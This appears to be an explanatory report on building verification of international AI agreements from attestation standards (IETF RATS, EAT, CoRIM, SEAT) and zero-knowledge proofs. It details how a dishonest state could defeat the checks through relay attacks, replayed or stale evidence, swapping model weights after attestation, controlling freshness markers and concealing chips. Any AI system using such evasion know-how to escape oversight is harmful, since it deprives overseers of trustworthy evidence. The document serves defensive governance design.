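# Attestation and zero-knowledge proof standards as a basis for verifying AI agreements

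## What does verifying an AI agreement require, and what could a standards body supply?

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways of proving a fact about a computation to someone who does not trust the computer's operator. In attestation, a processor signs a statement about the hardware and software it is running. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves mathematically that a calculation came out as stated, without revealing anything else. Both were first widely used in business, attestation mainly in cloud computing and zero-knowledge proofs mainly in blockchains. Since about 2023, a small research literature has proposed using them to let governments check each other's compliance with AI rules.

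Such checks belong to a verification regime, the rules, institutions and tools that parties to an agreement use to find out whether the others comply. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that verification detects cheating, deters states that expect to be caught, and lets a compliant state show that it complies. Some treaties cannot exist without verification. For example, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had spent decades working out how to verify compliance.

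Inspection also exposes information unrelated to the agreement. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his regime's security apparatus to attack it. Cryptography appeals to people who design AI agreements because a computer, unlike an inspector, can report one fact and withhold the rest. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could give the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, more room to cooperate on risks that cross borders.

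### State A, state B and four claims

Suppose states A and B have agreed to deploy powerful AI models only after testing them for dangerous abilities. A model in state A passed its tests in March. In June, a data centre there is answering millions of requests with what A says is the same model, and B wants to know whether it is.

The direct check would be to compare the model's weights with a copy from March. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. A will refuse, because giving B the weights would give B the model. B could instead send the model test questions from outside, but a dishonest operator might recognise them and route them to a different model.

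An agreement might need checks on other claims as well.

| Claim | A rule that depends on it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | Deploy only models that have passed evaluation | Test one model and deploy another |
| Which evaluation was run | Test every frontier model for weapons-related abilities | Run an easier test, or train the model to pass the real one |
| How much computing a training run used | Report or limit training above a set number of operations | Leave part of the training out of the report |
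| Where the chips are | Keep all AI chips in monitored sites | Build a data centre that nobody declares |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. The inspecting side must establish that declared models and outputs are genuine, that they have the properties the rules require, that known data centres are doing no unreported work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A state that means to cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so the inspecting side's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching one with that check.

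The weakest part of verification is probably the search for hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Signed statements and proofs do little here, because undeclared chips won't send them. Declaring locations is also sensitive, because a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they all are.

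### How the proofs work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A can therefore publish the hash of its model in March without revealing the weights, which cryptographers call a commitment. If A later produces a file, anyone can hash it and check whether it is the one A committed to.

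The hash alone does not settle B's question, because in June A could repeat the March string while running something else. B needs evidence of what is on the machine that does not depend on A's word. A digital signature provides part of that evidence. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If the private key is inside a processor where A cannot reach it, a signature can show that the statement came from the processor and not from A.

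A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data, or alter the code. Those parties can include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that many TEEs encrypt data before it goes out to memory and decrypt it only for computation. The industry calls the use of TEEs "confidential computing".

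Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a machine is running. In the consortium's account, the checking side opens a secure connection and sends the machine a fresh challenge. The machine passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component, which gathers evidence about the software, signs it together with the challenge, and sends both back. The checking side then verifies the signature, compares the evidence with the values it expects, and confirms that the response contains its challenge, which shows that the machine has not replayed an old answer.

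In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), such a signed document can include a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program that the TEE loaded, and a value *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the document to one input *x* and response *r*. The signature covers both values, and a chain of certificates links the signing key to the company behind the platform, such as Intel or Amazon.

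The measurement identifies a program, but weights often enter the machine as data that the program reads. The program must therefore hash the weights itself and put the result in the signed document, and state B must know that it does so. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attestation shows which code ran but not what that code does. To check, B can read the code, or the two states can have an agreed auditing program inspect it inside a TEE and attach the findings to the code's hash. The findings then apply to any later attested output from code with that hash.

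These parts let B check in June whether the model being served is the one tested in March. In March, an evaluation program that both states have read runs inside a TEE and signs a statement that weights with a certain hash passed a certain test. In June, the serving machine signs a statement giving the hash of the weights it is using to answer requests. B compares the two hashes without seeing the model.

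Commercial services do not yet routinely offer attested execution. Google and Amazon both sell trusted execution environments (TEEs), but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that their services for calling AI models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, do not make attested execution available to customers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 matters most for AI governance because its TEE is on the AI chip itself, but the method still needs research and development before a regulator or treaty body could rely on it.

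A zero-knowledge proof achieves the same result without the special processor. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. ZKProof, an initiative to standardize the technology, gives the example of someone proving that they live in the United States and are over 18 without showing a driving licence, which would also reveal their address and date of birth. Early versions required the two sides to send messages back and forth. Later ones need only one message, and a SNARK is a proof of this kind that is short enough to check quickly. A would send B an output together with a proof that it came from running a model whose weights have the March hash.

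### What state B has to trust

Attestation depends on trust in hardware and its maker. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a data owner who uses a TEE must trust at least whoever is responsible for the code and the manufacturer of the hardware. B can read code but cannot inspect a chip in the same way, because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge processor without destroying it, as Harack and colleagues note.

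Designers also built these systems to resist a weaker opponent than a state. The consortium's stated goal is that attacking a TEE should not be "economically or logically viable" for the machine's owner, and it acknowledges that nation states may weigh the costs differently. It excludes from its scope attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, as well as tampering when the factory makes the chip or installs its keys. State A owns the building, has unlimited time, and may have influence over the factory. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges confidential computing good enough to begin with for commercial models but thinks it "might be foolhardy" to bet on it against a determined United States or China. Baker and colleagues also expect current versions to be hackable.

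A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and correct code, so it doesn't matter to B who made A's processors. B must still be sure that the program behind the proof expresses the right statement, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless, and that the software that checks proofs has no bug that makes it accept false ones.

"Mathematics" here means assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve, and such assumptions can weaken. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers with results that its Claude model found. One describes new ways for a future quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that these attacks pose no immediate danger and that the other three papers support the security of this family of methods.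 Days later the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to quantum-resistant cryptography. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning.

Attestation has this problem too, because an attestation cannot be trusted without sound signatures, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Attestation may also be harder to repair than a proof system, which is software. The consortium's analysis calls replacing an outdated cryptographic method "generally impractical in hardware".

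Neither technique can establish a negative. A could run the evaluated model on every machine that B checks and a different one somewhere else.

### What a standards body can supply, and what it cannot

A standards body can supply shared definitions. Without them, two delegations could sign a text containing the word "attestation" and mean different things by it. RAND's guide, for example, uses the word for assurances about an AI model's fairness and performance, rather than for a processor signing a list of hashes. A standards body can also define data formats, so that B's software can read what A's machines send, and protocols, which set the order and required contents of messages. Some bodies publish reference implementations, which are open code showing how a specification is meant to work, and tests that manufacturers can use to check whether their products conform. Harack and colleagues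 want states to back interoperable verification standards now, before any treaty requires them.

None of this determines what A has promised. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes attestation as showing that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and leaves the user to define "good". For an AI agreement, someone has to negotiate that definition, and Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule, such as a ceiling on training operations or on a test score, may fail to capture the danger that worried the negotiators.

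The parties also have to choose trust anchors, the public keys or certificates that B's software accepts without further proof. A specification can define how to store and use them, but whether B should trust a key from a company under A's jurisdiction is a political decision.

Verification also requires people to inspect data centres for tampering and to decide, when a signature fails to verify, whether A cheated or a technician installed the wrong update. Koopmanschap and Barten say the basic components of an international AI agreement include rules, technical mechanisms, and an institution that enforces the rules and resolves disputes. Baker and colleagues list steps such an institution might take when the evidence is unclear, from requesting clarification to temporarily halting the machines.

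### The three bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that the internet runs on and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. Its remote attestation working group, RATS, produced the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The document names the roles in an attestation, including the Attester that produces evidence and the Verifier that appraises it, and is neutral about the type of processor and the content of the claims. In one of its examples, a manufacturer's server releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the customer's device has passed attestation.

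The Confidential Computing Consortium brings together hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The consortium publishes explanatory papers but no standards specifications. It mainly hosts open-source projects, including some that implement specifications written by the IETF, which doesn't produce implementations itself.

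ZKProof began in 2018 with a workshop in Boston and describes itself as an open initiative of industry and academia. It holds workshops every year and maintains a Community Reference on zero-knowledge proofs. Since May 2023 it has also had a team to develop specifications that might become standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology supports its work.

### When is a specification or a piece of code reusable?

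A company can adopt an unfinished specification and patch it later. Two rivals writing a treaty have less room for that, and for them five conditions matter:

1. The text is finished. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, the IETF's form of working document, and its authors can change it or let it lapse. An agreement needs a fixed text to refer to.
2. Working code exists. Writing software exposes ambiguities that readers of a specification miss, and a regime that starts from running code saves time.
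3. Independent reviewers have examined it. B will give little weight to the assurances of a vendor that sells to A, and the reverse holds too.
4. Both sides may use it and change it. Licences and patents decide this. ZKProof's *Charter, IP Policy, and Code of Conduct* puts its documents under a licence that permits reuse and adaptation, but asks only for "reasonable" and non-discriminatory terms where a patent covers the technology. The code in RFC 9334 carries a permissive BSD licence.
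5. No single party can switch it off. Openly licensed text and code, once copied, stay available to everyone. Keys are different: if the maker of A's chips stops vouching for them, or its government orders it to stop, B can no longer check A's machines, however good the specification is.

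## How does the IETF remote attestation architecture work, and how much of it is finished?

RFC 9334, the IETF's remote attestation architecture, describes the parties in an attestation and the messages they exchange. Its status is "Informational", so it is not a standard. It defines no message format, so two companies could both follow it and still build machines that cannot read each other's messages. Later IETF documents define the formats, but some of those documents are unfinished.

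RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of a machine, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. Attestation gives state B information about the trustworthiness of state A's machines, but B still has to choose whether to trust them.

### From measurement to decision

The machine in state A that is answering requests in June is the Attester, and it has at least two parts. The target environment is whatever B wants to know about, here the serving program and the weights it has loaded. The attesting environment examines the target by reading registers and hashing code and memory, records the findings as claims, and normally signs them. A claim is usually a name with a value, such as "firmware version" and "1.4". A set of claims is called evidence.

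The target must not be able to interfere with the attesting environment. A serving program that could change the measuring code or copy its signing key could report any hash A chose. A must also be unable to extract the key, even though it owns the machine. But Birkholz and colleagues set no minimum level of protection. In their account, it ranges from the operating system's ordinary isolation between programs to special hardware that resists attempts to open the chip or disturb its power supply. A treaty that required only "attestation" would therefore leave the level of protection unspecified.

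The machine's evidence goes to a Verifier, which also needs a reason to trust the signature on it, usually an endorsement. When a chip maker puts a private key into a chip, it can issue a certificate for the matching public key, vouching that the private key exists only inside that chip. The Verifier holds the maker's own key as a trust anchor and uses it to check the certificate.

An endorsement of this kind covers every chip the maker vouches for, wherever it is. B could narrow this by giving its Verifier a list of individual chips' keys, perhaps after inspecting those chips. Birkholz and colleagues say this narrowing is often important because someone with physical possession of a device can attack it. A company may therefore trust machines on its own premises but not machines that others own, and in an AI agreement every machine B wants to check belongs to someone else.

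The Verifier also needs reference values, which are the values it expects to find, and an appraisal policy for evidence, which contains the rules for comparing the evidence with those values. An invented example shows how they work together.

| Claim in the evidence | What the Verifier compares it with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made with key K | The chip maker's endorsement of K | Is the signature valid and the key genuine? |
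| Firmware version 1.4 | Versions 1.3 to 1.5 | Is it within the range? |
| Hash of the serving program | Hash of the program that both states have read | Are they equal? |
| Hash of the weights | Hashes of all models that passed evaluation | Is it in the set? |
| Challenge number | The number that the Verifier sent | Are they equal? |

The Verifier then writes and signs an attestation result, which may be a plain yes or no or may contain detailed claims about the machine. The result goes to the Relying Party, here B's treaty office, which applies a second policy, the appraisal policy for attestation results. For instance, the office might accept only results less than a day old from a Verifier on an agreed list. Until an acceptable result arrives, the office treats the machine as non-compliant.

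Splitting the work this way keeps B's rule simple. Evidence differs between chip makers, but a Verifier can translate it into neutral terms so that B can apply one rule to all of A's machines.

The architecture's last step fits an inspection less well. In most of RFC 9334's examples, the Relying Party controls something that the Attester wants, such as access to a network or the key to an encrypted file, and withholds it if attestation fails. B has nothing similar to withhold, because A's machine already has its electricity and weights. If attestation failed, B would learn that something is wrong, but the failure would not stop the machine.

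One example in RFC 9334 does include a way to stop it. A timer in a protected part of the device forces a reboot unless the device keeps receiving fresh attestation results. RFC 9334 presents this as a defence against malware that blocks updates. An agreement could use a similar timer for enforcement, but A would have to accept hardware that can interrupt its data centres.

### Who would see the evidence?

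Evidence describes a machine's hardware and software in detail, so an attacker could use it to find and exploit weak firmware. Evidence from every server in A's data centres would give B's intelligence services a list of targets. The route the evidence takes therefore matters a great deal to A.

RFC 9334 describes two ways for B to get the Verifier's result. In the passport model, A's machine sends its evidence to the Verifier, gets back a signed result, and passes the result to B, much as a citizen uses a birth certificate to get a passport and then shows only the passport at the border. In the background-check model, A's machine gives its evidence to B, which forwards it to the Verifier and gets the result back, like an employer asking a university to confirm an applicant's degree. B can also run the Verifier itself.

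| Arrangement | What B receives | Who can read the evidence | Whose appraisal B relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | The result | The Verifier's operator | The Verifier's operator |
| Background check, outside Verifier | The evidence and the result | The Verifier's operator, and B unless A encrypts it | The Verifier's operator |
| Background check, B runs the Verifier | The evidence, from which B works out the result | B | Its own |

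A would prefer the passport model, which reveals the least to B. It also gives A some control over timing, because the machine can store a result and present it later or to several parties. B would have to set a maximum age for results. B would also need its own list of the machines that should report, or A could present results only for the compliant ones.

B would prefer to run the Verifier. B would still depend on chip makers for endorsements, but nobody else could misreport the appraisal to it.

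Using an outside Verifier for the background check reveals to the Verifier's operator which machines B is checking and when (Mihalcea, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*). To keep B from reading the evidence it forwards, Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, recommend that the Attester encrypt the evidence to a key held only by the intended recipient, typically the Verifier.

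A compromise is possible because a Verifier can also be attested. Under RFC 9334, B may demand proof of what software the Verifier is running before accepting any result, and A may demand the same proof before sending any evidence. The two states could agree on a Verifier program, read its code, and check that the Verifier's machine is running only that code. They would then have to agree on whose hardware to use. The working group has also adopted a draft on using several Verifiers together.

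Another technique, Direct Anonymous Attestation, lets a machine prove that it is one of a large set of approved machines without revealing which one. A might like that, but B could find it harder to tell whether ten reports came from ten machines or from one. The IETF's draft on the technique has expired.

The choice of route also determines which formats the parties need. With a passport, B's software reads only results, so Birkholz and colleagues consider a common format more important for results than for evidence. The IETF has finished its format for evidence but is still working on its formats for results, so the passport, which A would probably prefer, is harder to build on existing standards.

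### One server, many Attesters

The two-part Attester is a simplification, because a computer starts up in stages and each stage can affect the next. RFC 9334 calls its treatment of this problem "layered attestation" and illustrates it with a device that has three layers:

1. The device starts running code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. Before handing over control, the ROM code measures the bootloader, the program that will choose and load the operating system.
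2. The bootloader starts. It now acts as the attesting environment for the next layer and measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The kernel starts. The evidence contains one set of claims about the bootloader, from the ROM, and another about the kernel, from the bootloader.

The bootloader must not be able to alter the ROM's claims about it, so the ROM either signs them or puts them in storage the bootloader cannot modify. Nothing measures the ROM itself, so the Verifier relies on the manufacturer's endorsement of it, which is why engineers call the ROM a root of trust.

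An AI agreement needs a longer chain, in which the kernel would measure the serving program and the serving program would hash the weights. B cares about the hash of the weights, which comes last, so an undetected fault in any earlier layer could make it false.

An AI server also contains several processors that start up separately. Its accelerators, main processor and network cards may each have their own firmware, signing key and manufacturer. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device. The RFC's example is a large router with many slots, each of which produces evidence about itself. Only the main slot can communicate with the Verifier, so it acts as the "lead Attester". It collects evidence from the other slots, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the Verifier.

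In an AI server, the main processor could act as the lead Attester. B would learn from its report on the layout how many accelerators the server holds, but the count would include only those the main processor can detect. If A rewired the server so that one accelerator had no link to the main processor, the report could omit that accelerator and still be valid.

The lead Attester can also appraise the other parts itself and send only the results. That would reveal less to B, and B's Verifier would not have to handle every manufacturer's evidence. But B would have to trust an appraisal made inside A's building.

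*The Entity Attestation Token* (RFC 9711, April 2025), by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a token format that composite devices can use. Its "submodules" let one token contain others, even in a different encoding, so a server could put its accelerators' tokens inside its own. The IETF is still at an early stage of agreeing exactly how an AI server should do this. In July 2026 individual authors updated a draft on a combined result for an Intel TEE and a GPU, but the working group has not adopted it.

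### Why evidence must be fresh

Suppose A's machine runs the evaluated model in March, produces valid evidence, and saves a copy. In June, A loads a different model and sends B the saved copy. The signature is still genuine and every hash still matches, so B needs a way to tell when the machine produced the evidence. RFC 9334 compares three ways to do this.

The simplest method in principle is a timestamp. The Attester signs the time along with its claims, and the Verifier subtracts that time from the current time to see how old the evidence is. This needs no request from B, but it needs a clock that A cannot change. Many TEEs have no internal clock, and the machine's owner controls the external one.

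A nonce is a random number that the Verifier sends as a challenge and the attesting environment signs together with its claims. The machine must have signed after the Verifier generated the number, so B needs no clock on A's side. Lundblade and colleagues require at least 64 bits of randomness, so an attacker would have to guess among more than 18 quintillion values.

A nonce dates the signature, but the measurement may be much older. A server might hash its weights when it starts up and repeat that hash for weeks. If B trusts the attesting environment to report how long ago it took the measurement, the Verifier can apply this test:

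(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < permitted age

Suppose the permitted age is one hour, the exchange takes five seconds, and the server hashed its weights 30 days ago. Judged by the nonce alone, the evidence would appear to be five seconds old. The full test gives an age of 30 days and five seconds, so the Verifier rejects the evidence.

Nonces become a burden when there are many machines, because the Verifier has to send each machine a number and remember it. Epoch markers avoid this by using the same identifier for all of them. A central distributor broadcasts a new identifier at intervals, every Attester includes the latest one in its evidence, and the Verifier checks that it is recent.

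The distributor then becomes a target. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an attacker who can tamper with the identifiers can effectively freeze time by holding all participants in one epoch, and an attacker who delays them can trick a Verifier into accepting old evidence as new. A would gain nothing by delaying the identifiers only on their way to its own machines, because its evidence would look stale. But if A ran the distributor, it could know the identifiers in advance and have its machines sign evidence for later epochs while they were still compliant. B should therefore run the distributor itself or share control of it.

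| Method | What it needs | Main weakness if A is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | A trustworthy clock at the Attester | A may control the clock |
| Nonce | A request from B's side for every check | The measurement may be older than the nonce |
| Epoch marker | A distributor that broadcasts identifiers | Whoever controls the distributor can falsify the date |

No method shows what a machine does after it signs, so A could load the evaluated model, attest, and swap models a minute later. Mihalcea writes that current systems cannot guarantee that later changes to a machine will comply with an agreed policy. Frequent checks shorten the period in which A could cheat but do not eliminate it. B can shorten it further by requiring a signature on each answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail* does this by including a hash of the input and response in the signed document.

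### Tying the evidence to the connection

In a relay attack, one machine presents another machine's fresh evidence as its own. Suppose A runs the evaluated model on an honest server and something else on a second server. B connects to the second server and sends a nonce. That server forwards the nonce to the honest one, gets back properly signed evidence, and passes it to B. The evidence passes every check described so far, so B goes on to exchange messages with an unmeasured machine. Mihalcea considers protection against relay attacks "paramount" for all uses of attestation over a secure connection, and cites a high-severity vulnerability recorded in 2026 as an example of what can happen without it.

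The remedy is to tie the evidence to one connection. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS. Two computers open a TLS connection with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which they work out secret keys that only they share. A certificate shows who is at the other end but not what software is running there.

Ritz and colleagues describe how to add that information. Both ends first derive a value unique to the connection, for example from the record of the handshake. From this they calculate two values, one for each end, so that evidence from one side cannot pass as evidence from the other. The attesting environment then signs its own side's value together with its claims. If A's second server relays evidence from the honest one, the value in that evidence will belong to a different connection and B will reject it.

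The honest server's TEE must also hold the key that identifies the server in the handshake, or another machine could use that key. Ritz and colleagues defer proof that the key is in the TEE to a separate draft.

A designer can place attestation inside the handshake, so that no data flows until the evidence has passed. Attestation can also come after the handshake, which lets the two sides repeat it during a long connection, but a failed check then doesn't protect data they have already exchanged. Ritz and colleagues suggest combining the two where a connection needs the benefits of both. B's inspectors might do so if they kept a connection open for months.

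This work belongs to a second IETF working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Under its charter, on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, the group is to write a standard that adds attestation to TLS 1.3 and its variant for datagrams. The group may define extensions but may not change existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys. It is also to involve researchers in formal analysis (mathematical checks of the protocol's security) while it writes the specification, which is a sensible precaution given the flaws in earlier designs.

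SEAT had not adopted a protocol by autumn 2026. In March, the chairs wanted to adopt a document on use cases, then compare solutions against it before adopting one, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* notes. By autumn the group had adopted the use cases, which include a governance body checking AI agents, but the IETF still listed all seven related drafts, including the proposed protocols, as individual submissions. One of the better-developed proposals sends attestation messages after the handshake through an existing TLS mechanism called exported authenticators. Its presenters called it "relatively mature" at a November 2025 meeting, but the IETF's *SEAT* notes from that meeting show that they had not yet settled how the two ends would agree on formats.

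### What the IETF has finished

A working group may adopt an Internet-Draft, revise it, and issue a "last call" for objections. The IETF's steering group then reviews it, and an editor prepares it for publication as an RFC. A published RFC never changes, so substantive corrections appear in a new RFC with its own number. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

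In late November 2026, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page listed eight RFCs from the attestation group, two documents awaiting publication and 14 active drafts. The table combines these statuses with descriptions from the documents themselves and from the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

| Document | What it supplies | Status in late November 2026 |
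|---|---|---|
| Architecture (RFC 9334) | Roles, messages and vocabulary | Informational RFC, January 2023 |
| TPM documents (RFC 9683 and RFC 9684) | Attestation of network devices that contain a security chip called a TPM | RFCs, December 2024; only RFC 9684 is a Proposed Standard |
| Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | A format for evidence, which can also carry results | Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
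| Unprotected claims sets (RFC 9781) | A label for unsigned claims that travel over a secure channel | Proposed Standard, May 2025 |
| Token media types (RFC 9782) | Labels that identify these tokens to other software | Proposed Standard, May 2025 |
| Conceptual Message Wrapper (RFC 9999) | A common envelope for all attestation messages | Proposed Standard, July 2026 |
| Measured Component (RFC 10013) | A format for one measured item, such as a piece of firmware | Proposed Standard, July 2026 |
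| Endorsements | An explanation of endorsements and reference values, without a format | Awaiting publication as an Informational RFC |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | A format for endorsements and reference values | Draft in last call |
| Reference Interaction Models | Patterns for requesting, sending or streaming evidence | Draft in last call |
| Attestation Results for Secure Interactions | Common terms for results from different kinds of machine | Working group draft |
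| EAT Attestation Results | A signed message that carries those terms | Working group draft |
| Epoch Markers | Formats for the identifiers that show freshness | Working group draft |

An agreement could therefore cite a fixed specification for the evidence that A's machines send, but not for the reference values B would check that evidence against, or for a purpose-built message reporting the outcome.

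Even the finished formats leave many choices to their users. RFC 9711 (Lundblade and colleagues) defines the Entity Attestation Token as a framework for defining tokens, and no claim in it is mandatory. By default, software ignores any claim that it doesn't recognise. Two states could therefore both conform to RFC 9711 even if one state's machines omitted the hash of the model weights and the other state's software ignored that claim. To prevent that, they would have to write a profile, a document that fixes which claims a token must contain and which cryptographic methods it uses. Because RFC 9711 adds no restrictions on those methods, a profile could require quantum-resistant signatures.

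RFC 9999 solves the narrower problem of giving attestation messages a shared structure, so that each protocol does not have to define its own way of handling them, according to the RFC Editor's announcement, *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026). It does not standardize the messages' contents. Mihalcea notes that Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM have their own evidence formats. B's Verifier would need software to read each format it received.

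RFC 10013, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component* (Frost, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what an AI agreement needs. It defines a record with a name, an optional version, and either a hash or the raw value of the thing measured. Data stored in a file system can be a measured component, which suggests that a file of model weights could be one. An optional field identifies parties that have signed the component, and the RFC gives third-party auditors as a possible example. If a joint testing body signed each model that passed its evaluation, attestation evidence could refer to that signature. The format already has working code in Go, according to the approval notice from the IESG, the IETF's steering group.

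CoRIM is the most important of the unfinished documents because appraisal cannot begin without reference values. A chip maker would use it to publish the correct hashes for its firmware, and a testing body might use it to publish the hashes of approved models. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) argues that a separate Verifier is needed because evidence is too complex for every Relying Party to appraise, and that the Verifier needs trusted inputs from manufacturers and others.

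The draft is 163 pages long and has been in last call since 27 October 2025, according to the IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* history. Fioccola (2026) reviewed it in January for the IETF's operations area and found only minor concerns to resolve before publication. One of the group's milestones was to split the draft to make it more readable. Chip makers also need to specify how they will use the format. Engineers have written draft CoRIM profiles for Intel and Arm processors, but no draft on the group's list has Nvidia or AMD in its title.

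The documents on attestation results are further from finished. They would give Relying Parties a "trustworthiness vector", a set of ratings for different aspects of a machine, expressed in the same terms for all hardware. The message format also records the context of an appraisal, so an auditor can later reconstruct how the Verifier reached its ratings. That record would be useful when two states disagree about a failed check.

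It is uncertain when any of this will be ready, because the IETF's earlier schedules have slipped. It planned to put the common terms for results into last call in November 2023 and to submit CoRIM for publication in March 2024, but missed both dates. Newer milestones for the results documents, set for spring 2026, have also passed. States writing an agreement would have to wait for the finished standards, or copy a draft into the agreement and maintain the text themselves.

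### The rule that nobody standardizes

Even when finished, the documents in the table will not standardize the appraisal policies that determine whether a machine passes. Under RFC 9334, a Verifier applies one policy and a Relying Party another, but the IETF attestation group's charter puts formats for writing both policies and protocols for delivering them "out of scope". SEAT's use-case document also excludes appraisal policies. Lundblade and colleagues likewise set no rules for how a Verifier must process a token, because they consider this "a matter of local policy".

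It is convenient for companies to set their own rules for appraising evidence, because a bank and a hospital have different reasons to reject a machine and neither needs the other to agree. Two states verifying an agreement need exactly the same rule. Suppose state A's Verifier accepts firmware that is a year old, while state B's rejects anything older than six months. Given identical evidence, endorsements and reference values for a server with year-old firmware, A's Verifier will report that the server complies and B's that it does not, even though both have followed every IETF document correctly.

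The parties would therefore have to write the policy themselves and choose a language for it that software can execute. A jointly approved Verifier could include the policy in what it measures and reports, so that each side could confirm which version was in force. The parties would also have to decide who may see the policy. Birkholz and colleagues recommend considering the confidentiality of policies and reference values, because an attacker could learn from them how a system defends itself, but A would need to read the policy to comply with it.

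Some of the policy's hardest clauses would concern missing evidence. RFC 9334 lists an unreachable Verifier as one way the passport model can fail. The cause might be a broken cable, routine maintenance, or A disconnecting a data centre to retrain a model. The agreement would have to specify how many hours B must wait for evidence before treating its absence as a violation.

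## Can attestation formats express the claims an AI agreement needs checked?

An Entity Attestation Token can carry any claim that its users define, so attestation formats can express everything an AI agreement might need checked. A machine could report "this training run used 10^25 operations" as easily as its firmware version. But a signature on a token proves only that the holder of a key made the statement, so state B needs to know what else supports each kind of claim.

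Few of the formats designed for AI have any official standing. In late November 2026, the IETF's attestation group had 14 adopted drafts, none with "AI" in its title. The drafts with "AI" in their titles were individual submissions, which carry no endorsement from the group. One of them proposes a way to protect "OpenAI and Anthropic Claude Model Information" from being copied. In July, Yogesh Deshpande invited the group's mailing list to a side meeting on "Remote Attestation Challenges for AI Agents", but side meetings are informal and cannot adopt documents.

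### Which model is running

The most detailed proposal is *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026). Each time a model answers a request, the serving program would sign a short record, called a receipt, from inside a TEE. A receipt has 16 required claims and two optional ones. The table shows the main claims.

| Claims in the receipt | What they contain | How B could check them |
|---|---|---|
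| Model hash | Hash of the model's files | Compare it with the hash from March |
| Request hash and response hash | Hashes of one question and its answer | Recompute them from the question B sent and the answer it got |
| Nonce (optional) | B's random number | Compare it with the number B sent |
| Measurements | Hashes of the firmware, kernel and program | Compare them with a statement that the processor signed |
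| Attestation document hash | A link to the processor's statement | Obtain the statement and hash it |
| Model name, time, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode | The program's description of itself and its work | No independent check |

For the claims in the last row, B must rely on what the program reports. Tsyrulnikov lets B use the security mode only to reject a receipt from a program that reports it is not running in production, and B gives no weight to the value "production". Earlier work on the Entity Attestation Token included a claim in which a device rated its own security, but the IETF group removed it before publishing RFC 9711 because such a rating proves nothing.

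B can compare the model hash with the March hash it already has. But the program itself reports the model hash, so B also has to read the code that loads the weights. If the program hashed the weights file on disk and then read it again to load the model, A could swap the file between the two reads. A safe program first copies the weights into protected memory, then hashes that copy.

Two individual drafts on the IETF's list, dated 25 and 26 November 2026, concern this gap between a reported hash and a running model. According to their titles, one covers "Model Admission and Runtime Binding" and the other covers "Inference Execution and Result Binding". The group has not adopted either draft.

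Even an honestly reported hash identifies only the stored files, not the calculation the machine performs. Operators often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. If the serving program quantizes the weights after hashing them, the hash still matches the one from March, although the running model differs numerically from the tested one. If A quantizes first and stores the result, the hash changes and the check fails, even though A made the file from the approved model. An agreement would have to list the conversions it permits or require a test of every version.

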